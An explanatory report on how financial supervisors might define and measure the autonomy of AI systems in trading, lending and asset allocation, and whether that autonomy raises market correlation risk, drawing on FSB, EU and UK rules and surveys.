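# Autonomous AI in Trading, Lending and Portfolio Decisions: How Supervisors Can Measure It and Whether It Raises Correlation Risk

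## The claim and the decisions it concerns

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body in Basel that coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It looks for weaknesses that could spread from one institution to the rest of the financial system, and its recommendations are not binding. It has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible source of such weaknesses since at least 2017. Banks, funds and trading firms use AI to help decide what to buy and sell, whom to lend to and how to divide a portfolio. As they hand more of each decision to software, some regulators worry that the software at many firms will do the same thing at the same time.

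In one short paragraph of *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), the FSB suggests that authorities learn more about "AI-automated trading strategies, credit decisions and asset allocation in key markets". It says that more autonomy may raise the risk of AI-driven market correlations, and the only reason it gives is "a lack of human intervention". It also says that firms should assess "the specific risk of the application" as part of their risk management, and that authorities could encourage them to share enough of that assessment to support oversight and the monitoring of systemic risk.

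The FSB uses cautious wording throughout. It says that authorities "could explore ways" to learn more and that autonomy "may" matter, but it does not specify what an adequate assessment would contain. It closes by hoping that talks with stakeholders will help achieve "this balance" without explaining what should be balanced. Presumably it meant supervisors' need for information and firms' wish to keep their strategies private.

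The reason it gives is ambiguous too. A lack of human intervention could mean that nobody is there to stop a machine about to sell into a falling market, or that human traders would have disagreed, some buying while others sold. The remedy depends on which is meant. One alert person with an off switch at each firm might be enough to deal with unattended machines. The switch would do much less to restore disagreement, because if forty people all press it at once, they have also acted alike.

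The FSB offered no evidence for the link. It wrote that there is "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, though it added that this could change as quickly as the technology does. Supervisors have no direct measures, such as stress tests or a gauge of how AI models interact, so the FSB listed autonomy as a proxy indicator, something measurable that stands in for what they cannot observe. Few of the authorities it surveyed collect data on AI-related correlations, and the FSB (2025) described monitoring efforts as "still at an early stage" when it announced the report. Evidence may therefore be scarce because little data has been collected, because the effect is small, or both.

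The FSB did cite *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao. The paper found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, return variance and bid–ask spreads, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. This suggests that investors rely on ChatGPT. But many of them presumably read its answers and then placed their own orders, so even if using the same chatbot made their trades more alike, humans were still making the decisions.

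Elsewhere the FSB has mostly traced correlation to a different cause. A month after the report, Sibel Oezcan of its secretariat gave a talk in Helsinki, and the slides, Oezcan (2025), in *AI and Financial Stability*, pair market correlations with "common models & data", while the level of automation appears among the indicators for governance. In June 2026 the FSB followed with a consultation, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on what firms themselves should do. There it attributed herding to reliance on common models, datasets or infrastructure. Under a separate heading it warned that people cannot practicably watch AI agents in real time as their use grows, and it did not join the two points. (The final version came out in October 2026 with 12 voluntary practices, among them human oversight in proportion to autonomy, as DIGIT's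 *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported.)

The claim that autonomy itself raises correlation is a small part of the FSB's thinking, but it is worth testing because supervisors may act on it. Counting the decisions that no person approves is probably easier than measuring how similar two firms' models are. If the risk comes from similarity, supervisors could end up with good data on autonomy but not on the cause of the risk.

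### Trading, allocation and credit

A trading decision is a choice to buy or sell something now, at some price. Traders at banks and hedge funds make these decisions, as do market makers, which are firms that quote buying and selling prices all day and earn the difference. A person might make a few dozen in a day, while the fastest automated firms send and cancel orders within millionths of a second. Trades have an immediate effect on prices, which economists call price impact. A large sell order, for example, uses up the best offers to buy, so the next seller has to accept less.

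According to the FSB, systematic trading firms, which trade by model, were among the first to adopt machine learning, and current uses include high-frequency trading, volatility forecasting and gauging sentiment in news and earnings calls. Most newer tools stop short of placing orders. Some large banks and brokers, for example, have given their traders research agents that compare hedging strategies across several data sources. As of June 2026, the FSB saw little evidence that firms were using generative AI, which produces text and images, for fully autonomous trading. Firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare execution instructions. Whether such agents count as autonomous depends on whether a person still has to send those instructions.

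Asset allocation is slower. A portfolio manager, an investment committee or the trustees of a pension fund decide how to divide money among shares, bonds and other assets, often monthly or quarterly. Prices move only when somebody trades on the decision, and a large fund may spread its trades over days or weeks to limit their effect on prices. But robo-advisers, online services that manage savings with little human involvement, can rebalance a client's portfolio whenever it drifts from its target. Many funds also run a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts exposure when volatility or losses pass a limit. This can lead to heavy selling on a single day. The FSB found large asset managers using machine learning to optimise portfolios, and several institutions using AI in robo-advice for tasks ranging from profiling customers to rebalancing.

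Credit decisions concern whether to lend, how much and on what terms, and whether to raise or cut a borrower's existing limit. A credit officer or committee usually decides on a business loan over days or weeks. Software often decides on a credit card application within seconds, and a large lender may process thousands of applications a day. Turning down a borrower moves no market price, but when enough households and firms cannot borrow, they spend and invest less. This effect takes at least weeks, and more often quarters, to appear.

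Software also already makes many lending decisions by itself. The FSB reports that several banks use machine-learning models to approve or decline requests for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits, often using data that traditional credit files lack, such as cash flow. In small-business lending, AI more often prepares material for people to decide on. One medium-sized commercial bank built an assistant that extracts figures from a company's accounts and drafts the credit proposal. A preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The bank's approvers, who still sign off, rated over 70% of the generated material as valuable for reference. Another bank uses models to monitor existing borrowers for early signs of trouble. In 2022 the models flagged, at least three months before repayment problems began, over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad.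 The bank used the warnings to renegotiate with customers, but a more nervous lender could use them to cut credit lines.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* says that use of advanced AI is likely to grow in credit and insurance underwriting over the coming years, and that this could change where capital goes. According to the FSB, banks are still more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for back-office work, partly because they find it hard to explain what the models do.

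### Rules, learned models and agents

The term "AI" covers quite different systems, which public debate about correlated trading tends to conflate. In the simplest, a programmer writes a fixed rule, such as selling a share once it falls 5% below its purchase price. Anyone with access to the rule can work out in advance what will trigger it.

Developers choose a machine-learning model's data and goal, but they don't write its decision rule. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit past examples, such as which borrowers repaid or which shares rose the next day. Two banks that train on similar records can end up with similar models without communicating.

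A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. An LLM agent is a system built on an LLM that plans and carries out actions, such as reading news and placing orders. The FSB uses the broader term "agentic AI". An LLM agent can react to events that its programmers did not list, such as an odd phrase in a central banker's speech, so its behaviour is hard to predict from outside. Building a leading model is so expensive that, as the FSB observed, financial firms often have to use a ready-made one or go without. Many firms' agents may therefore be built on the same few models.

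How a system acquired its rule is separate from how freely it acts. The FSB's 2025 glossary defines machine learning partly by "limited or no human intervention", nearly the phrase the FSB used for autonomy, but in this definition the phrase describes how an algorithm improves with experience. A bank can have a neural network score a mortgage application and leave the decision to an officer. A simple stop-loss order involves no learning, yet it sells without human intervention once the price reaches a set level.

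Better Markets, an American advocacy group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, shows how easily automation and AI can be confused. In its response to the 2026 consultation, it urged the FSB to treat correlation between models and strategies as a first-order risk in its own right. It argued that the danger is "not hypothetical" because algorithms already account for an estimated 60–70% of trades and because a crash in cryptocurrencies in October 2025 set off about $19.3 billion of forced liquidations. Those are reasons to take automation seriously, but they are weak evidence about AI. The trading figure includes simple execution rules, and a crypto exchange typically liquidates a borrower's position when the collateral falls below a preset level. The crash is better evidence that a shared trigger can do harm without AI.

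### One firm or the whole system

Most financial supervision is micro-prudential, meaning that it looks at one firm at a time. Supervisors check whether a bank has enough capital, understands its models and could survive a bad year. Macro-prudential, or system-wide, surveillance looks at what happens when all the firms act at once. In a workshop report on AI, OSFI, the Canadian supervisor of banks and insurers, calls a system stable if it absorbs shocks and does not amplify them.

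Firms that each pass inspection can still fail that test as a group. Suppose a fund holds €100 million of a company's shares, and investors trade €500 million of those shares on a normal day. The fund's risk managers correctly conclude that they could sell the whole holding within a day at a tolerable price. Now suppose 40 funds each hold the same amount and have the same trigger for selling. When that trigger occurs, together they try to sell €4 billion in one day, which is eight days' worth of normal trading. Each assessment was sound on the assumption that the other funds would not sell at the same time.

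The FSB noted that many supervisors already examine model risk inside individual institutions, and that building measures across institutions is harder. Its paragraph on autonomy concerns both levels. The FSB expects each firm to write an assessment of its own application, but the danger arises from how firms behave collectively, and no firm can see the others' positions or code.

### Five premises

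Five things must be true for the FSB's concern to hold and its remedy to work. The first four make up the claim about markets, which fails if any of them is false, and the fifth is about the remedy. The five are related (for example, systems that respond alike also tend to have a larger joint effect), but evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

1. **Supervisors can define and measure autonomy.** They need a usable account of how much of a decision, from signal to execution, happens without a person able and likely to change it in time. A form that records "human approval: yes" does not settle whether the human ever refuses.
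2. **Automated systems at different firms respond alike.** This has to hold for systems that competitors built separately and have every reason to make different, and it has to hold in the unusual conditions where it would matter most.
3. **Their joint response moves prices or credit harmfully.** Acting together is often harmless or even useful. When a company admits to fraud, its share price ought to fall, and quickly.
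4. **People would have responded differently, or later.** Investors and bankers panicked in unison long before computers. The comparison has to be with what real traders and loan officers do under pressure.
5. **Firms' own assessments can reveal the danger.** A firm can describe its models, its data suppliers and the conditions under which it would sell or stop lending. Someone would then have to put many such descriptions side by side, in a form that allows comparison.

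## What it means for a financial decision to be autonomous

The first premise is that supervisors can define and measure autonomy. This is difficult if they ask firms to give each system one label, such as "assisted" or "fully autonomous", because the right label usually changes partway through a decision. Suppose a pension fund sells €80 million of shares. A portfolio manager reads a model's forecast and chooses what to sell. A trader then passes the order to an execution algorithm, software that splits it into 4,000 small orders and chooses the time and price of each. If a supervisor records the whole sale as either autonomous or human-led, her record will leave out either the manager's choice of what to sell or the software's choice of timing and prices.

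### Six stages of a decision

Splitting the decision into stages is more informative. The same six stages apply to trading and lending, although a fast system may complete the first five in well under a second.

| Stage | When a fund trades | When a bank lends |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A forecast that a share will fall | A score for the risk that the applicant won't repay |
| Choice | Sell or hold | Approve or refuse |
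| Size | How many shares | How much credit |
| Timing | Today, or spread over a week | At once, or after more documents arrive |
| Execution | Prices, venues and types of order | Signing the contract and paying out |
| Later reversal | Cancelling what remains of the order, or buying the shares back | Reconsidering a refusal, or cutting the limit |

At each stage a supervisor needs to know who or what decides, whether a person could step in before the decision takes effect, and how often anyone does. The answers give fairly exact meanings to three terms that are often used loosely. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Humans are out of the loop if nobody approves the decision or could react in time, so they learn about it from the results.

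Whether a person is on the loop depends on how quickly they can intervene compared with how quickly the system acts. If a person needs ten seconds to notice that a trading system is malfunctioning and switch it off, a system that sends 500 orders a second will have sent 5,000 by then. That person is on the loop for the strategy as a whole, because they can end it, but out of the loop for any single order, because they can't react in time to stop it.

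How autonomous a financial decision is, from signal to execution, depends on whether a person is able and likely to change it in time. These are separate tests. A night-shift employee who has an off switch but must first phone a manager for permission may not be able to act in time. A credit officer who has approved every proposal for a year can refuse the next one but may be unlikely to. The usual measure of likelihood is the override rate, the share of a system's proposed decisions that people change or refuse.

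Reversing a decision after execution doesn't make it less autonomous, but it affects how much a mistake costs. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can often grant it a few days later, but a fund that wrongly sells shares can buy them back only at the new price, which its own selling may have moved for everyone else.

### Algorithmic trading under MiFID II

Supervisors might hope to borrow the legal definitions that already exist for trading and credit. The EU defines algorithmic trading in MiFID II, its main law on investment firms and trading venues. *Article 4 Definitions*, from the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, gives the definition as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after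 submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without setting any parameter, confirm them, or handle trades after execution. The UK has kept essentially the same wording in the *algorithmic trading* entry of the FCA rulebook's glossary.

A firm can count as an algorithmic trader even if a human approves every order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) treats trading as having "limited or no human intervention" if software makes a decision at any single stage, from creating an order to carrying it out. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses firms that require a trader to authorise orders before they go out. Some of these firms may argue that they don't trade algorithmically, but according to the briefing, the authorisation does not change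 the fact that an algorithm set a parameter.

This makes sense given what the rules are for. ESMA worries that a badly set price or quantity could disrupt a market, whoever placed the order. But a definition this broad is of little use for measuring autonomy, because nearly everyone meets it. ESMA itself says that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. *Don't be fooled by statistics*, a post on the trade website Finextra, made the same point, concluding that nearly all traders probably use stop orders or iceberg orders (which show the market only part of their size) at some point.

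What the definition of algorithmic trading excludes matters for correlation. Software that only picks a venue is outside the definition, but software that also slices an order or redirects the unfilled part is inside it, according to ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022). Under ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016), a firm that only passes a client's order to another firm is not trading algorithmically, even if the second firm is. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a separate answer under the same title, exempts algorithms that only alert a trader to an opportunity, provided the execution is not algorithmic. If one model sent the same alert to traders at forty firms and they all sold by hand, none of them would count as trading algorithmically, even though the same signal prompted every sale.

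MiFID II also has a stricter category, high-frequency trading. It requires infrastructure built for speed, such as servers placed next to an exchange's, a system that acts "without human intervention for individual trades or orders", and a high rate of messages (orders, quotes and cancellations). The Commission set the threshold at an average of two messages a second in any one instrument, or four a second across all instruments. This definition comes closer to identifying trading that nobody could check order by order, but it mixes autonomy with speed, so it excludes an AI agent that places two large trades a day without human approval.

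EU reporting rules partly separate the stages. Finextra's *Do you invest or do you execute* describes how firms must report the algorithms behind investment decisions separately from those behind execution decisions. But each report lists either a person or an algorithm, so a manager who always follows the model's advice and one who never does could both appear as the person responsible.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

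For credit, the closest legal test is in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right belongs to natural persons, so it does not cover decisions about loans to companies.

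Trading counts as algorithmic if even one parameter is automated, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, limited lenders' ability to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the private German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and supplies them to lenders.

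A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

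The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. The second condition was met, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

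The court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, applicants could be left without the explanation they had a right to. SCHUFA would have made no decision, so it wouldn't have to explain the score's logic. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally didn't have the information to explain the score. The court therefore placed the legal decision at the signal stage, where the outcome was in practice settled, even though the bank formally made the choice.

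That is close to what a measure of autonomy needs, because it depends on how people use a system's output and not only on whether they sign. But the court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", the phrase in the question put to it. The finding about banks was also limited to refusals after low scores, and banks may well have been more willing to use their own judgement about applicants with high scores.

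The court did not ban automated scoring. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human therefore typically becomes involved at the reversal stage, when an applicant complains. This can help a person whom the model has assessed wrongly, but it does little to stop a model that has started refusing thousands of people, because most of them may never complain.

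Article 22 may still change. The European Commission has proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, objected that the amendment would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The package was on its way to the European Parliament in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

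### Four hard cases

The pension fund's sale is the easiest of the hard cases because a person clearly chose to sell. The manager is in the loop for the decision to sell and for the €80 million total. The trader is on the loop while the algorithm works, because she can cancel whatever it hasn't yet sold. Everyone is out of the loop for the individual orders, which average €20,000 and which the algorithm may place faster than anyone can read them. All three descriptions are correct, so a supervisor who counted orders would find 4,000 automated decisions, while one who counted investment decisions would find one human decision.

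ESMA's guidance on safety limits addresses a similar problem. If a firm caps only the size of the small orders that make up a larger one, an error in the total can go undetected, so ESMA expects firms to check both levels. It also expects "hard blocks", which stop any order above a set price, value or volume. Traders cannot override these by themselves, even with a colleague's consent. According to ESMA's briefing, they can override "soft blocks", which are warnings at lower thresholds. A trader may therefore be free to stop the system but not to push an order past a hard block. The question of whether a person can override the system is too vague unless it distinguishes between these two powers.

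Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 of a model's proposals in an eight-hour day and approves 99.5% of them. On paper, a human is in the loop for every loan, but the officer has an average of 2.4 minutes for each file and changes only one. A supervisor can't tell from the 0.5% override rate alone whether the model is good and the officer checks carefully, or the officer has stopped checking.

The average may also obscure the most important decisions. Suppose 199 of the files are for loans of €10,000 and the one the officer changes is for €2 million. The override rate is 0.5% by number but about 50% by value. A figure from a calm year also doesn't show how the officer would respond if the model began refusing every restaurant in town in a recession. For that, a supervisor would want the override rate for refusals alone, in the weeks when refusals rose. The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA suggests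 that a model with this much influence plays a determining role. But that case concerned a score from an outside agency, and the court did not rule on a bank that produces its own score and has an officer open every file.

With a robo-adviser the difficulty is that people decided everything, but long before. Say an investment committee sets a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds and tells the software to rebalance whenever shares drift more than five percentage points from the target. If bonds hold their value, shares must fall about 18.5% before they make up only 55% of the portfolio. At that point the software buys shares, without asking anyone. ESMA counts automated rebalancing by pre-defined rules as algorithmic trading. Nobody is in the loop on the day, and if the committee meets quarterly, it may first discuss the purchase weeks later. Yet the software has no discretion at all. (In this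 example it also buys when others are selling, a reminder that autonomous trading can steady a market.)

A loss limit caps how much a firm can lose through an LLM agent, but it barely constrains what the agent does. Suppose a firm gives an agent €10 million to trade and tells it to stop if it loses €500,000. Within that limit, the agent reads the news, forms a view, picks a strategy and places orders. It could buy falling shares in the morning and sell them in the afternoon without coming near the limit. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and describes such systems as a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the results feeding back into later decisions. Some of the designs also let the agent change its own strategy code.

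Existing rules are hard to apply to such an agent. The Commission's test for limited human intervention refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters", and an agent that invents its strategy as it goes has few such parameters, though it would be odd if more freedom took a system outside the rules. Testing is a bigger problem. EU firms must test a trading strategy before using it and again after any material change, and must approve and record each such change. ESMA's examples of changes that may call for retesting include new rules for setting price, timing or quantity, and the retraining of machine-learning components. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An agent that rewrites its strategy during the trading day would seem to need a new test before it trades again. In practice, a firm would probably have to restrict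 it to strategies tested in advance, which would remove much of the freedom that distinguishes it from the robo-adviser.

### Two per cent or 70 per cent

Even with clear definitions, the measured share of a bank's AI that is autonomous depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose a bank has 50 AI use cases. Forty-nine of them summarise documents, flag suspected fraud, forecast prices or do similar work, and people act on the results. The fiftieth is a market-making engine that quotes and trades all day without anyone approving its orders. By number of use cases, 2% of the bank's AI is fully autonomous. But if the engine accounts for €7 billion of the €10 billion the bank trades each month, the share by traded value is 70%.

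Portfolio managers choose the other €3 billion of trades, and execution algorithms carry them out. These trades also count as algorithmic trading under MiFID II, so by that definition the figure is 100%. If the managers sell €200 million of shares on a bad day while the engine buys as much as it sells, the engine's share of the bank's net selling that day is zero. The bank could therefore truthfully report 0%, 2%, 70% or 100%, depending on the measure.

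The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decision-making. The Bank asked firms separately how much each use case mattered, so the 2% doesn't measure how much money those systems controlled.

Traded value is a better measure than the number of use cases, but it can also mislead. A market maker's purchases and sales largely cancel out, so gross value overstates its pressure on prices. Average traded value can understate the effect of a risk overlay, which may trade very little for eleven months and then account for most of a fund's selling on the worst day of the year. Supervisors would need gross and net figures for both ordinary and bad days. In lending, the equivalent measure is the value of credit approved, refused or withdrawn.

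A usable measure of autonomy therefore needs at least five dimensions: which stages software decides, the value involved, how long a person has to intervene, how often people override the software, and how freely the system can change its strategy. A supervisor might record the four hard cases as follows.

| | Execution algorithm | Loan officer and model | Robo-adviser | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
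| Stages decided by software | Timing and execution | Signal, and in practice most choices | Choice to execution, by a fixed rule | Signal to execution |
| Value | €80 million order | About €4 million of applications a day | All portfolios under the rule | €10 million |
| Time to intervene | Almost none per small order; longer for the rest of the sale | 2.4 minutes per file | Little on the day; months to change the rule | Depends on how fast it trades |
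| Override rate | Share of sales that traders stop early | 0.5% by number, about 50% by value | How often staff suspend rebalancing | How often staff block or reverse a trade |
| Freedom to change strategy | Small: tactics only | None between model updates | None | Large, within the loss limit |

Combining the five into a single score would require arbitrary weights and hide useful differences. The robo-adviser and the LLM agent would both score as highly autonomous, since nobody approves the trades of either. But a supervisor could work out from the robo-adviser's rule how much it would buy after a 20% fall in share prices, whereas she would have to run the agent through many simulated falls and repeat the exercise whenever it changed its strategy.

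## How supervisors can find out how much is automated

Supervisors' existing data contains few of those five entries for the large trading desks and lenders in their country. Most of what authorities know about automation comes from questionnaires in which firms count their AI systems, and these counts don't show how much money is involved or how much time anyone had to step in. Some other records come much closer to providing the five entries, especially for trading, although supervisors mostly collect them to catch market abuse.

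### What authorities collect now

In early 2025 the FSB asked its member authorities how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collect data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms, and most of these exercises are voluntary. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none do so more often, so a supervisor might not learn for nearly a year that a bank has replaced an AI assistant with an agent.

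The answers are also hard to compare. Some authorities use the OECD's or the EU's definition of AI, some have written their own, and a few have none. Some firms that buy a model and adapt it report it as a third-party model, while others report it as an internal one. This matters for correlation because two "internal" models may have started as the same product.

Few authorities monitor correlation. Some of them ask firms to rank herding and the use of common models against other AI risks, and others cover correlation in their work on whether too many firms depend on the same suppliers.

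A larger survey found even less monitoring. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. Only 24% collect data on how firms adopt AI, and 43% neither do so nor plan to within two years. Of the 115 that answered the question on AI-driven market correlations, six track them and 66 have no plans to. The 24% figure does not necessarily contradict the FSB's "large majority", because the FSB's members oversee most of the big financial centres, whereas 61% of the authorities in the Cambridge sample are in emerging and developing economies, many of them short of money and technical staff.

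To fill the gaps, the FSB proposed direct and proxy indicators. The direct indicators of adoption include inventories of AI uses, sorted by activity, type of AI and importance to the firm, and the share of firms that use AI for each purpose. The proxies for adoption include patents, job advertisements and technology spending. The proxies for correlation include autonomy, the number of firms that use each popular pre-trained model or data source, and statistical tests of whether prices move together more where firms use more AI. The FSB warned that such tests may fail to establish causation, partly because firms reveal so little about their use of AI.

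Some public proxies are cheap to obtain and updated often but show almost nothing about whether a person or an AI makes the decisions. The US Census Bureau publishes figures every two weeks on whether businesses use AI to produce goods and services. Securities and investment firms use it more than lenders do, although lenders' use rose sharply in 2025. The largest US banks have filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. But a patent on a trading model doesn't show whether the bank ever used it or whether a trader approves its orders.

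### What firms have reported

The best-known figures on autonomy are still those that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in November 2024. The 118 firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involve some automated decision-making. The Bank describes 24% "of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions by itself but is meant to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases. Another 2% of all use cases are fully autonomous, so on this reading the two categories together make up about 15% of use cases, not 26%.

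Firms also rated the importance of each use case. They put 16% in the highest category and 62% in the lowest, but the published results do not combine these ratings with the figures on autonomy. The fully autonomous 2% could therefore all be in the lowest category, or they could make up as much as an eighth of the highest. The Bank could presumably calculate the overlap from the answers it already holds.

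The survey can't separate trading, credit and asset allocation either. The Bank published the share of use cases in each business area, such as 22% in operations and IT and 11% in retail banking, but not the degree of automation in each. Of the 118 firms, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks, so only 31 represented non-bank lenders, asset managers, brokers, payment firms and exchanges. Because the survey counted use cases, firms with more of them also have more influence on the results. The median firm had nine, while the median large international bank had 49.

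The figures are two years old and predate the recent spread of LLM agents. The Bank and the FCA are working on an update, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has more recent figures, from 352 financial firms, and it separates credit from trading. It found that 54% of firms use AI for credit risk and underwriting at least as a pilot, and 26% have deployed it fully. For "trading and portfolio intelligence", the figures are about 32% and 8%. That category combines trading with portfolio management, so there is no separate figure for asset allocation.

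These figures measure adoption, not autonomy. A bank whose model drafts a memo for the credit committee counts the same as one whose model rejects applicants by itself. The researchers also asked about agentic AI, which 52% of firms were at least piloting and 23% had taken beyond the pilot stage, but they asked about the firm as a whole. Since the most common uses of AI in the sample were process automation and other internal work, many of these agents probably play no part in trading or lending.

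The sample is also a poor guide to systemic risk. Participation was voluntary, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Of the firms that took part, 37% had 50 employees or fewer, and only 19 had more than 50,000. If those 19 include a few of the world's largest banks, their actions could matter more to markets than those of the other 333 firms.

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms increasingly use AI to support decisions in algorithmic trading, robo-advice and investment research. The word "support" is ambiguous about whether a person or the AI makes the decision. According to the FSB, IOSCO also acknowledged that it lacked the data to monitor AI-related correlations.

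The other comes from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets. According to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions with practitioners, market-facing AI usually sits inside automated trading systems that "do not operate with full autonomy" and remain subject to human supervision and intervention. It is most often used in small modules of larger systems. Lambert (2026) reported in *AI in Markets* that FMSB didn't try to define AI because progress soon makes definitions outdated.

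This is reassuring about AI, but less so about automation. Suppose an AI module estimates how much of a bond the market can absorb, and ordinary code turns the estimate into orders and sends them. The AI has decided very little, yet nobody has approved the orders. If a supervisor asked this firm how autonomous its AI was, it could truthfully answer "not very". Asking what share of its orders a person had approved would show her that almost none were.

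### Transaction reports and order tags

EU supervisors already receive better data on trading than a survey would provide. Investment firms must report their trades in most listed instruments to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report gives the price, quantity and time, and has separate fields for who or what made the investment decision and who or what executed the trade.

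A supervisor could use these fields to measure automation by value on days of market stress. Suppose the firms that report trades in one stock sold a net €300 million of it during a ten-minute fall. People decided on and executed €40 million of those sales. They decided on another €170 million but left the execution to algorithms, and algorithms did both for the remaining €90 million. Algorithms therefore made the investment decision for 30% of the net selling and executed 87% of it. The supervisor could then run the same calculation for an ordinary morning to see whether these percentages change under stress, which no survey can show.

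The fields have several weaknesses besides the one already described, that a manager who always follows a model still appears as the person responsible:

- **Shared algorithms.** Each firm assigns its own codes, so one vendor's algorithm at ten firms can appear under ten different codes. The reports can help measure autonomy, but they don't show whether firms rely on the same software.
- **Type of system.** A simple stop-loss rule and an LLM agent both appear as an algorithm.
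- **Funds.** The investment-decision field covers firms that trade for themselves or manage a client's portfolio. Many fund management companies don't file these reports at all. Their brokers do, and a broker doesn't know whether a person or a model at the fund chose to sell. Much asset allocation is therefore missing.
- **Trades that never happen.** In a crash, market makers can do as much harm by withdrawing their quotes as others do by selling. A withdrawn quote produces no transaction and so no report.

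Order records help with the last of these. EU trading venues must keep data on orders as well as trades, including who or what made the decision, and give it to regulators on request. The data can also go into an index of market fragility.

The reporting rules may change. ESMA consulted on revisions in 2024 and in 2025 began a broader review to simplify reporting and reduce its cost. Supervisors have a clear reason to defend the two fields on decisions, since replacing them with a new data collection would probably cost firms more than keeping them.

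A February 2025 circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires algorithmic orders that retail investors send through brokers to carry an identifier provided by the exchange. SEBI phased the system in and planned to apply it fully to brokers in April 2026. It also separates algorithms whose logic users can see and replicate from "black box" ones. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register it again if its logic changes.

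An exchange with such tags can see that thousands of customers are selling on one product's instructions, which would be hard to see in EU transaction reports. But the rules concern retail investors, who may matter little in a market where institutions do most of the trading. Investors who write their own programs also have to register them only if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second. An LLM agent that places three large orders an hour would fall well below any such threshold.

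Lending has no equivalent of the daily transaction report. The euro area's credit register, AnaCredit, lists individual loans to companies but not the applications that banks refuse. American mortgage data come closer, because since 2018 many US lenders have had to report which automated underwriting system they used for an application, what the system recommended and what they finally did. A regulator can use this to estimate how often lenders depart from the software's advice. But the data cover only mortgages, and most lenders file them once a year, which is too late to spot a sudden rise in refusals.

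### Inventories, examinations and override logs

Supervisors can also find evidence inside firms. Large banks keep inventories of their models that record each one's purpose, owner and importance rating. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a review of research on LLM trading agents, that the UK's bank supervisor applies its model-risk principles to all models that inform business decisions, including AI, and that Canada's rules will explicitly cover AI from May 2027. In the United States, the guidance that replaced the old standard in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank's inventory could meet the guidance and still omit its AI agents.

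Supervisors can easily request an inventory because it already exists, and they could ask firms to add the dimensions of autonomy to each entry. But an inventory records what a model is for, which may differ from what it now does. An agent may start to use new tools or trade more often after someone rewrites its prompt. Ren and colleagues suggest basing an agent's risk rating on its observed behaviour: which tools it uses, how often it acts, how large its orders are and how often people override it. None of the studies they reviewed had rated an agent this way.

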